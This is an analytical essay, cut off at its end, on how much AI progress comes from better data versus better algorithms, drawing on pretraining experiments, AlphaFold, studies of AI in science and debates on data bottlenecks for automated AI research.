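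In a test, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic's lead on this task was about four months. Anthropic ran the comparison and competes with Zhipu, but it had little to gain from showing that a rival had almost caught up, except perhaps support for stricter rules on open models.

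Leaders may also have data that followers can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. Followers can't get that feedback from published papers or a rival's outputs, and a developer that releases weights doesn't see what people do with the model on their own machines. If this training works well, a shortage of data will hold back followers before it holds back the leaders.

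## An experiment separating better data from better model design

Anthropic, OpenAI and the labs trailing them usually change their training data and their models at the same time, so nobody can tell from their records which change brought the improvement. Some people have argued for a decade that data accounts for most of it. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016) found that six AI breakthroughs came on average 18 years after the key algorithm but less than 3 years after the key dataset. Google's image classifier of 2014, for example, used a variant of a 25-year-old method and a 4-year-old collection of labelled images, ImageNet. He suggested that datasets might have been the limit. His comparison favours data, because he dated each algorithm from an early version and left out the later improvements and faster chips that made it work.

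Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that language models owe most of their efficiency gains to better data, which would help explain a puzzle that Epoch AI describes. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If the computation needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Companies value better data enough that Surge AI, which sells it, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. But companies decide how much to spend based on what they expect from the data, so this revenue doesn't measure how much the data improved their models.

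### Training old models on new data

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how much progress came from data and how much from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public dataset and a published model recipe, meaning the design of the network and the settings for training it. They then trained small language models using recipes and data from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse. Each run used up to 10^19 operations.

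The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published their methods. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet. Its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use pretraining loss, because a model predicts text better when that text resembles its training data. They repeated runs with different random starting points because benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

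Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, had already called data "the real driver of progress" in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. One of his reasons was that followers catch up within months. He thought this would be harder if progress came mostly from training tricks that they can't copy from a model's outputs.

### How to read a gain off a curve

Benchmark scores are hard to compare with anything else, so Patel and Han converted them into compute efficiency gains, which they call multipliers. The usual method is to train each combination of recipe and data at several compute budgets and plot its score against the number of operations. A better combination gives a higher curve, and the horizontal distance between the two curves is the gain. If the old combination needs 10^19 operations to score 40 points and the new one needs only 2 × 10^18, the gain is a factor of five.

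At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 (1.51-fold a year), and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year).

Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. This ratio exaggerates the difference because efficiency gains multiply. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, or about 3.6 halvings, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.9 halvings. Counted in halvings, data contributed a little less than twice as much.

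### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from better recipes and better data are mostly independent, so a new recipe helps about as much with old data as with new. They base this on an additive formula that gives each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points and explains 88% of the variance in scores.

The reported gain from improving data and model design together is 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. If the separate gains were fully independent, they should multiply to about 44 times.

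The scores can add up neatly even when the multipliers do not multiply. The table gives invented scores for four combinations.

| Training operations | Old recipe, old data | New recipe, old data | Old recipe, new data | New recipe, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 3.2 × 10^18 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 10^19 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

In every row, the improvement in the last column is exactly the sum of the improvements from the recipe and the data. To score 40, the old recipe with the old data needs 10^19 operations. The new recipe alone needs 3.2 times fewer, and the new data alone needs 10 times fewer. Both together also need only 10 times fewer, rather than the 32 times fewer that multiplying the two gains would give, because the new recipe doesn't help yet at 10^18 operations. Something similar could happen in a real experiment, since a very small model that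 is mostly guessing at multiple-choice questions may score about the same whatever its design.

The result changes if we use the same table to calculate how much computation the old combination would need to match the others' scores at 10^19. If it kept gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase, it would need 10 times as much to match the new recipe alone, 10 times as much to match the new data alone, and 100 times as much to match both together, so the gains now multiply exactly. As Epoch AI also points out, a single multiplier fully describes an improvement only when the curves are parallel.

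Alternatively, the improvements may really overlap, so a model with good data gains less from a good recipe. The 88% does not rule this out, because data caused most of the variation in scores. Suppose the old combination scores 30, the new recipe raises that to 32, the new data raises it to 36, and both together reach only 36. The new recipe then adds nothing when used with the new data, but an additive formula would still explain 96% of the variance.

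The gains from changes to the model itself often overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an old design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The parts of a modern model suit one another, so removing an improvement makes it look more important than it was when it was first added.

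Because the improvements overlap, the credit each one gets also depends on which came first. If better data came first, it provided a factor of 12 and better recipes added a factor of 1.25, for a total of 15. Data then gets 92% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If better recipes came first, they provided a factor of 3.7 and data added a factor of about 4, which gives data 52%. Data gets more than half the credit in both cases, but "mostly" could mean anything from a bare majority to nearly all of it.

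### How far the result reaches

The largest runs in the experiment, at 10^19 operations, were tiny. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with that much compute has about 290 million parameters and trains on about 5.8 billion tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, according to Patel's earlier essay. Under that rule, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would have been enough for the experiment, so the factor of 12 measures data quality, not quantity, and can't show whether anyone is running out of data.

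Frontier runs use around 10^26 operations, or ten million times as many, and careful data selection may help less at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so useless text harms its performance a lot. Patel and Han think a large model may do better when trained on nearly everything, even if much of it is poor. A developer who keeps only the best pages also has to repeat them dozens of times to fill a large training run, which tends to give worse results than using a larger, more mixed dataset. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, found that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

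Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which Li and colleagues tested datasets with 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, close to the factor of 12 that Patel and Han found at scales up to a thousand times smaller. But most older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of one another, so large gains from data may come from a few unusually good datasets.

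The experiment probably undervalues better recipes at the frontier. It supports Millidge's claim about data, but Millidge also argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that work on model design mainly serves to remove obstacles to larger training runs. For example, QK-norm, which limits the size of certain numbers inside the model, hardly changes the loss of a small model, but a large one can become unstable without it. Another example is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Millidge estimates that the largest models without it have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the largest with it have about 10 trillion.

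Patel and Han accept this point. Their method assigns almost no value to a change that does nothing for a small model but allows a training run a hundred times larger, even if a company could not have trained its best model without that change.

The choice of tests may also have favoured better data over better model design. UltraFineWeb's makers selected pages by predicting which would improve a model's performance, whereas most changes to recipes have no connection to any particular benchmark. If the selection favoured pages that resemble school questions and answers, part of the factor of 12 comes from better preparation for the tests. The gain would still be useful for answering such questions, but it might not carry over to programming or research.

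The experiment also leaves out two major sources of recent progress, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but the experiment can't explain why because its recipes end in 2025.

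### Gains that depend on scale

Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress mostly came from comparing published models, without training any. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the source of the usual estimate of about threefold a year, put the total gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Epoch AI found that other estimates, including their margins of error, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies changed their methods while they were also buying more chips, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting bias could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower than one such estimate.

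Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold gain. At small scale, all the changes they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Adding figures from other studies for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76 times, which is 290 times too small to account for the full gain.

Their explanation is that a few changes help much more at large scale. They trained modern Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

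L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could remove. A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. That looks like a small difference, but halving the removable loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation. For the Transformer, that is about 1,700 times as much, and for the LSTM about 31,000 times. The further anyone scales up, the further the LSTM falls behind.

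The other change that depends on scale is in how developers use more computation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that the model and the data should grow at about the same rate. With a thousand times as much computation, the earlier advice meant using about 6.5 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule, with the constants Gundlach and colleagues use, implies about 44 times as much. Researchers usually count the Chinchilla rule as a better algorithm, but only a developer with enough data can benefit from it.

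Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, scaled by the 2020 advice | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 |
| Total (after rounding) | 3,360 |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

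Gundlach and colleagues warn against treating that missing 6.5 as the contribution of better data, although it is not far from Patel and Han's factor of 12. They did not test any datasets, and they say the gap could come from data selection, tokenizers, many small improvements they left out, or errors in their own curves. Those errors could be large, because the researchers extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to either 485 or 35,860, and the higher figure would leave no gap to explain.

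The missing factor also means something different from Patel and Han's. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of web text, and data chosen to improve exam answers may not improve those predictions much.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the biggest change in design, the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found little progress in small models after that switch. Replacing four parts of an early Transformer with modern ones made it only 1.33 times as efficient, which is consistent with a modest gain from recipes since 2019. Changes in design would probably account for far more of the progress in a comparison that ran from the LSTMs of 2012 to models of frontier size.

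Whether there seems to be any progress can even depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when compared with ordinary Transformers. That factor of two is in doubt, since Forethought cites studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with scale and reaches a factor of 7 or even 20.

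If most gains need larger training runs, faster research alone will achieve less than past trends suggest. Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have halved about every 13 months, and almost all of that would have come from the move to Transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress at four- to eightfold a year in its analysis of Meta's Llama models. It assumes that gains are the same at every scale, for lack of data to test this.

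Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small for the figures that AI companies probably use. He supposes that a company compares each new model with its own methods from a year before. In his invented example, the company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well, a gain of about 3.3. At the 2025 budget of 10^25, the new methods might show a gain of 2.5. Most of the gain remains at the smaller budget because training runs only tripled in that year, whereas a comparison with LSTMs includes a decade of growth. Davidson doesn't know whether real companies' figures look like this, and he asks them to publish the numbers.

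A method that saves little computation in a small run and a great deal in a large one favors the companies with the most chips, even if everyone can read about it. Such scale-dependent gains would be another reason not to use catch-up efficiency to estimate progress at the frontier.

### A breakdown of one cheap model

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, includes kinds of progress that neither experiment could fully measure. Byrnes lists five:

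- changes to the core learning algorithm
- methods that let models handle long texts
- engineering that gets more out of particular chips
- better data
- changes such as reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency gains

Patel and Han counted operations, not time or money, so their measure doesn't include the gains from engineering that makes the same operations faster or cheaper. FlashAttention, a faster way to run one part of the Transformer, tripled the speed of some training runs without reducing the number of operations. Byrnes argues that such savings can't continue forever, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

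He checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of four factors:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
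| Engineering for particular chips | 2.5 times |
| Better data | 8 times |
| Product | 600 times |

Only the total of 600 is a measurement. Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to it, and he says he has no experience of training language models. Still, his guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms, published seven months before Patel and Han's results, are reasonably close to their 12.0 and 3.7. Without hardware, the total saving is a factor of 100, and data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. This share is a little below the lowest that Patel and Han's figures allow, partly because the factor of 100 also includes engineering.

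### Choosing data is research

Even if data's share is large, it matters what kind of work improved the data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel described the experiment to Greenblatt before the results were in and asked him to predict them. Greenblatt replied that "data" covers two very different things. A company can pay experts to write more examples, or researchers can find better ways to collect and select existing text.

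Greenblatt thinks pretraining data improved almost entirely in the second way. He called the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, another carefully filtered web dataset, "better described as an algorithmic improvement". Researchers also had more text to choose from because more people were posting online by then, but he expects this mattered much less than better scraping and filtering.

AI agents could do much of this work. An agent can write a new filter, train a small model on the pages it keeps, compare the scores and try again. A run with 10^19 operations takes about seven hours on one Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed, so a company that set aside 10,000 such chips could test more than 30,000 filters a day. AI made rapid progress in mathematics under the same conditions, with results that come back quickly and that a computer can score.

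The main difficulty is that a filter that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or even harm it. Researchers would have to repeat the most promising tests at larger scale, and chips would then limit progress more than ideas. The web is also finite, so selection will eventually run out of good pages. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data could replace those pages.

They agree with Greenblatt that automated research could greatly speed up this kind of progress. In the simple model of frontier growth, most of their factor of 12 therefore counts as research speed rather than data supply. Researchers could have built a dataset like UltraFineWeb years earlier if they had known which pages to keep, but they had to run experiments to find out. So even if better data accounts for a large share of the gains, research effort may still have been the limit.

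## Protein structures and forty years of scientific papers

An AI agent can test a new way of filtering web pages in hours, because the pages already exist and a computer can score the result. Biologists who want to know a protein's shape have to measure it. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Gene sequencing reveals the order of the amino acids cheaply. But measuring the shape takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

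### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acids. The company trained it on about 100,000 proteins whose shapes scientists had measured since the 1970s. Measuring them all again would cost about $10 billion, at $100,000 per protein. Training the second version, AlphaFold2, took about a week and a half on 128 processor cores, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

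AlphaFold2 also relies heavily on evolutionary information. Related proteins in different species usually fold similarly, and two amino acids that touch tend to change together over time. By comparing many related sequences, the system can work out which parts of the chain lie close together. It is much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and gains little from more than 100.

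We can use the results of a contest called CASP to examine whether new data or better methods brought the breakthrough. Every two years, teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored almost 90 in 2020, roughly the accuracy of an experiment. But AlphaFold2's training set contained no structures released after April 2018, so measurements made between the two contests can't explain the rise of about 30 points. AlphaFold2 could look up newer structures while making a prediction, but it did nearly as well without them. Extra sequences helped more, as the average score fell by 6.1 points when Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence collections.

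Some of the improvement came from synthetic data. Jumper and colleagues trained a first network on measured structures and used it to predict about 356,000 more. They then trained the final network from scratch on a mixture of the two, with predictions making up three-quarters of the examples. The researchers had only the first network's own confidence to tell good predictions from bad ones, whereas mathematicians can have a computer reject every wrong proof. Even so, the predictions made the final network considerably more accurate.

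In 2020, then, better methods were what had been missing. AlphaFold2's rivals had the same public structures to learn from, and the next best team's typical error was almost three times as large. But no method could have worked this well without the preceding decades of measurement.

### Where measurements are scarce

By the 2024 contest, predictions for most single proteins matched the measured shapes about as closely as experimental error allows. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells. When no related structure was already known, nearly all the predictions were poor and AI did no better than traditional methods.

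Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason predictions are worse for RNA than for proteins is probably a shortage of measured RNA structures. After Hill and Stein removed duplicates and coronavirus structures from the public archive, about 164,000 protein structures remained, compared with fewer than 5,000 others, mostly DNA and RNA. RNA may also be harder to predict for physical reasons, so the shortage may not explain the whole gap.

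Antibodies are difficult for a different reason. An antibody and the molecule it binds share no evolutionary history that would show which of their parts touch. The best team in 2024 combined AlphaFold with older physics-based methods, but its predictions were poor for three of the eight targets in this group.

Some of these problems have since become easier. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a system called IsoDDE. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that it was about 76% accurate on antibodies and their targets, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. On a test of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, IsoDDE succeeded in half of the cases least like anything in its training data, while AlphaFold 3 succeeded in less than a quarter.

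Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) attributes the improvement to new network designs and training procedures. If that is the whole explanation, research is still making progress where a shortage of data seemed to set the limit. But the company keeps the system secret, so outsiders can't rule out that private measurements helped. Several open models now roughly match AlphaFold 3, but the frontier has already moved beyond it.

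Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect training data to grow, especially for proteins with drug-like molecules attached. CASP closed the prediction stage of its next contest in August 2026 and scheduled the conference for December. If the contest's RNA predictions have improved a great deal without many new RNA structures to train on, the case that data limits RNA prediction will be weaker.

### Forty-one million papers

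AlphaFold is one tool in one field, but Hao, Xu and colleagues studied AI use across several fields in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026). They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, then used it to find papers that applied AI in these fields. Compared with experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means finding every AI paper and flagging no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The method misses scientists who used AI but did not mention it in the abstract.

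Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. In physics, those who used AI received 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who did not, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Much of the citation advantage comes from publishing more, since dividing the second ratio by the first gives about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

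Junior scientists, whom Hao and colleagues define as those who have not yet led a project, also seemed to benefit.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Chance that a junior scientist becomes a project leader | 45% | About 40% |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |

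The evidence for a higher chance of becoming a leader is weak. The increase was statistically significant in only four of the six fields, even under a lenient test. Teams that use AI also have about one fewer junior member, so AI may help the juniors who get a place while reducing the number of places. Those juniors may also become leaders sooner because there are fewer of them for each leader, even if AI doesn't improve their skills.

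### Does AI narrow science?

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Each list is a point in space. For a sample of papers, they found the average point and measured the distance from it to the most remote paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where KE is the "knowledge extent", pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. A measure based on the most remote paper could depend on a few oddities, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread over topics, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated.

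The 4.63% is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. It doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics, because more than 99% of the papers in the study did not use AI and still cover the wider range. Science could narrow if AI use spreads and the difference persists.

Hao and colleagues argue that AI draws work towards areas that already have plenty of data. They found that how much scientists used AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, its funding or the impact of earlier work on it. Papers citing the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

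But AI papers would cluster in data-rich areas even if AI had not led any scientist to change topics. Suppose a field has ten equally popular topics and only three have large datasets. Only scientists working on those three can use AI, so AI papers will cover three topics and other papers will cover all ten, even though nobody has switched. To show that AI draws scientists to data-rich topics, a study has to track what they work on before and after an AI tool arrives.

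Selection affects the career results too, because stronger scientists may adopt AI first. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers had been similar and still found an advantage for those who used AI, so past success does not account for all of it. Ambition, money and good collaborators could still lead to both AI use and more papers, and the researchers say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and the citation gap between them and less-cited colleagues then widened. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities. Both findings can be true if the strongest researchers at those universities were the ones who used it.

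The study also provides little evidence about today's AI agents. The most common AI methods it covers include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise images. Language models appear only in the last few years, and Hao and colleagues describe their results for that period as preliminary.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) examines newer tools. It identifies social scientists, including economists and psychologists, whose papers began to use words that became common after ChatGPT's release. These researchers published 72% more in 2025 than similar researchers whose writing had not changed this way. The average standing of the journals they published in rose by only about 1%.

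The 72% is much smaller than the threefold difference that Hao and colleagues found, though the tools and fields differ. It may still be too high, because an author has to publish something before the telltale words can appear. The gains were largest for early-career researchers and those from countries whose languages are least like English. That resembles the pattern among customer support agents and suggests that AI helped researchers more with writing than with making discoveries.

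### When AI sends people somewhere new

AlphaFold's release allows a before-and-after comparison, which the larger study lacks. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked what share of the proteins structural biologists chose were unlike any already measured. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold2's release in 2021 it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the old trend would have put it. Papers that cited AlphaFold accounted for most of the change.

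Sun and colleagues explain this by arguing that some scientists move to the projects where a tool most improves the chance of success. Suppose AI raises the chance of solving a familiar protein from 80% to 88% and a strange one from 10% to 30%. Success becomes 1.1 times as likely for the familiar protein and three times as likely for the strange one, so some scientists will switch to strange proteins. A tool that helped mostly with familiar proteins would have the opposite effect.

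The result contradicts the idea that AI always pulls science towards well-studied subjects. But the change occurred mainly for proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicted with confidence. Many of these had no measured structure but plenty of related gene sequences, which AlphaFold allowed scientists to use instead. The result therefore doesn't show that AI works without data.

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, offers a theory that allows for both narrowing and widening. His model places questions along a line, and scientists know the answers at a few points. The AI can fill gaps between known points but can't go beyond them. If trials have established a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, for instance, it can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100. Without AI, uncertainty about a question inside a gap is

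σ² = d(X − d) / X

where X is the width of the gap and d is the distance to the nearest known point. People use an answer only if its uncertainty is below some limit. With a limit of 1, they can use every answer in a gap 4 units wide. In a gap of 8 units, they can use only the answers within about 1.2 units of either end, which is 29% of the gap. An AI able to fill the wider gap makes all of it usable.

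Scientists in the model earn rewards according to how much their discoveries improve other people's decisions, so the size of the gaps in knowledge that AI can fill affects what they choose to study. Suppose a scientist without AI would aim for a discovery 3 units beyond what is known. A weak AI that can fill gaps of only 1 unit doesn't change that choice. A moderate AI that can fill gaps of 2.5 may reduce novelty, because the scientist may aim for 2.5 instead so that the AI can answer everything in between. A strong AI that can fill gaps of 8 increases novelty, because more distant discoveries become worth the effort.

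The older tools in the 41-million-paper study could belong to the moderate stage, and AlphaFold to the strong one. This is hard to test because the theory can fit either result unless someone measures a tool's reach separately. The assumption that AI only fills gaps also looks doubtful in mathematics after this autumn. In the model, scientists make the discoveries, at a cost that rises with uncertainty. That still fairly describes fields where a discovery requires a new measurement.

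### Using data faster and measuring faster

AI can speed up the use of existing data without speeding up the collection of new data. DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, and a year later it had published a prediction for every known protein, more than 200 million in all. According to Hill and Stein, scientists kept measuring structures at nearly the same rate over the following years. Their data only cover structures submitted up to early 2024, so the effects of newer AI can't be judged from them.

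Structural biologists did use the predictions. By 2024, about a fifth of new structures came with papers that cited AlphaFold2. A predicted shape gives researchers a starting point for turning raw measurements into a model of the protein, but they still have to produce and purify the protein and make the measurements. The median time from collecting the data to submitting a structure is 11 months. If the work before that takes a year, halving the 11 months with AI would make the whole project 1.3 times as fast. Even eliminating them would make it only 1.9 times as fast.

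A steady number of structures could also hide some progress. Sun and colleagues found that structures in papers citing AlphaFold tended to be made from poorer raw data, yet were as good as others made from data of the same quality. Scientists may have used the time they saved to attempt harder proteins.

Research that uses structures benefited sooner from faster prediction. Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on proteins without a measured structure rose by 15% to 40%, relative to proteins that already had one. For example, AlphaFold helped biologists studying zebrafish fertilisation to suspect that a little-known sperm protein was part of a group that recognises the egg, though they still had to test the idea with experiments. Early drug testing on newly predicted proteins showed no similar rise, but the data are noisy and leave out much of companies' private work.

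Hao and colleagues conclude that science needs AI that can gather new kinds of data as well as analyse old ones. Automated laboratories are the obvious way to do this. Hao and colleagues note that systems driven by ChatGPT have already helped some chemists and materials scientists run more experiments, choosing each one based on earlier results. So AI can help produce measurements, but we can't tell from the increase in experiments how much faster the field makes discoveries.

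The gain will also depend on whether experiments can run at the same time. A laboratory that goes from running 100 three-week experiments at once to running 1,000 collects ten times as much data, but it still completes only about 17 rounds a year. That could make building a training set of RNA structures nearly ten times faster, since one measurement rarely has to wait for another. A drug programme that needs the result of each round to design the next would gain much less.

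## Would automated AI research run out of useful data?

Many people expect AI to automate AI research before other sciences, partly because AI researchers rarely have to wait for a laboratory. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

Some forecasters expect automated AI research to start a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster and faster without new chips. The first systems to fully automate AI development could produce far better systems within months, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI.

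But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* uses a number, r, for how many times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes the AI workforce four times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much research, so the workforce completes it in half the time. If one doubling of the total takes 12 months, the next two take 6 and 3. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, and if r is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. Past estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, though 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says there is a good chance that r is above 1.

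A shortage of data could upset this forecast by making every step slower or by making later steps harder than r implies.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage:

- **Quantity:** a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty.
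- **Quality:** the data cover the right skill but show it done badly. A developer may have plenty of amateur solutions to mathematics problems and few careful ones by experts.
- **Coverage:** the data leave out a skill altogether. A collection of finished spreadsheets shows what a bank's financial model looks like, but not how an analyst builds one.

AI developers have an enormous amount of code to train models on, but few records of how good researchers decide which experiments to run. Forethought thinks this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if models keep failing to apply what they learn in one environment to another. It is confident only that data won't stop progress after AI has caught up with human researchers.

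### Why sceptics expect data to run short

Current models need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen 100,000 times as many. Models also seem to need separate training examples for each skill. Patel describes data companies recruiting specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that at least hundreds of experts are needed to write examples and marking schemes for each skill.

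Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that more efficient learning would not solve the shortage of useful data, because the necessary records do not exist for most work. Even a model that needed a thousand times less data could not learn without any. Programming is unusual because the code people leave behind is the work itself, while for most other jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

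Simulated practice may not fill the gap, because an AI system that has never negotiated a real contract has no reliable way to tell whether its simulation rewards good negotiating. Reed points out that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company finds out whether customers want a new product by offering it to them, and computation can't fully replace their response.

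Reed's essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability at everything else. An AI system could become an excellent AI researcher and remain a poor negotiator, so Reed's argument alone does not rule out a software intelligence explosion.

In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, Reed extends the objection to AI research. The work includes running enormous computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and making chips, and much of the knowledge required is in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that developers would need months of recordings and that their first attempt to use them would fail. Such delays could add several years.

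AI's results in mathematics this autumn came after Reed's essay, but they don't answer an objection about work that a computer can't check.

### What the laboratories buy

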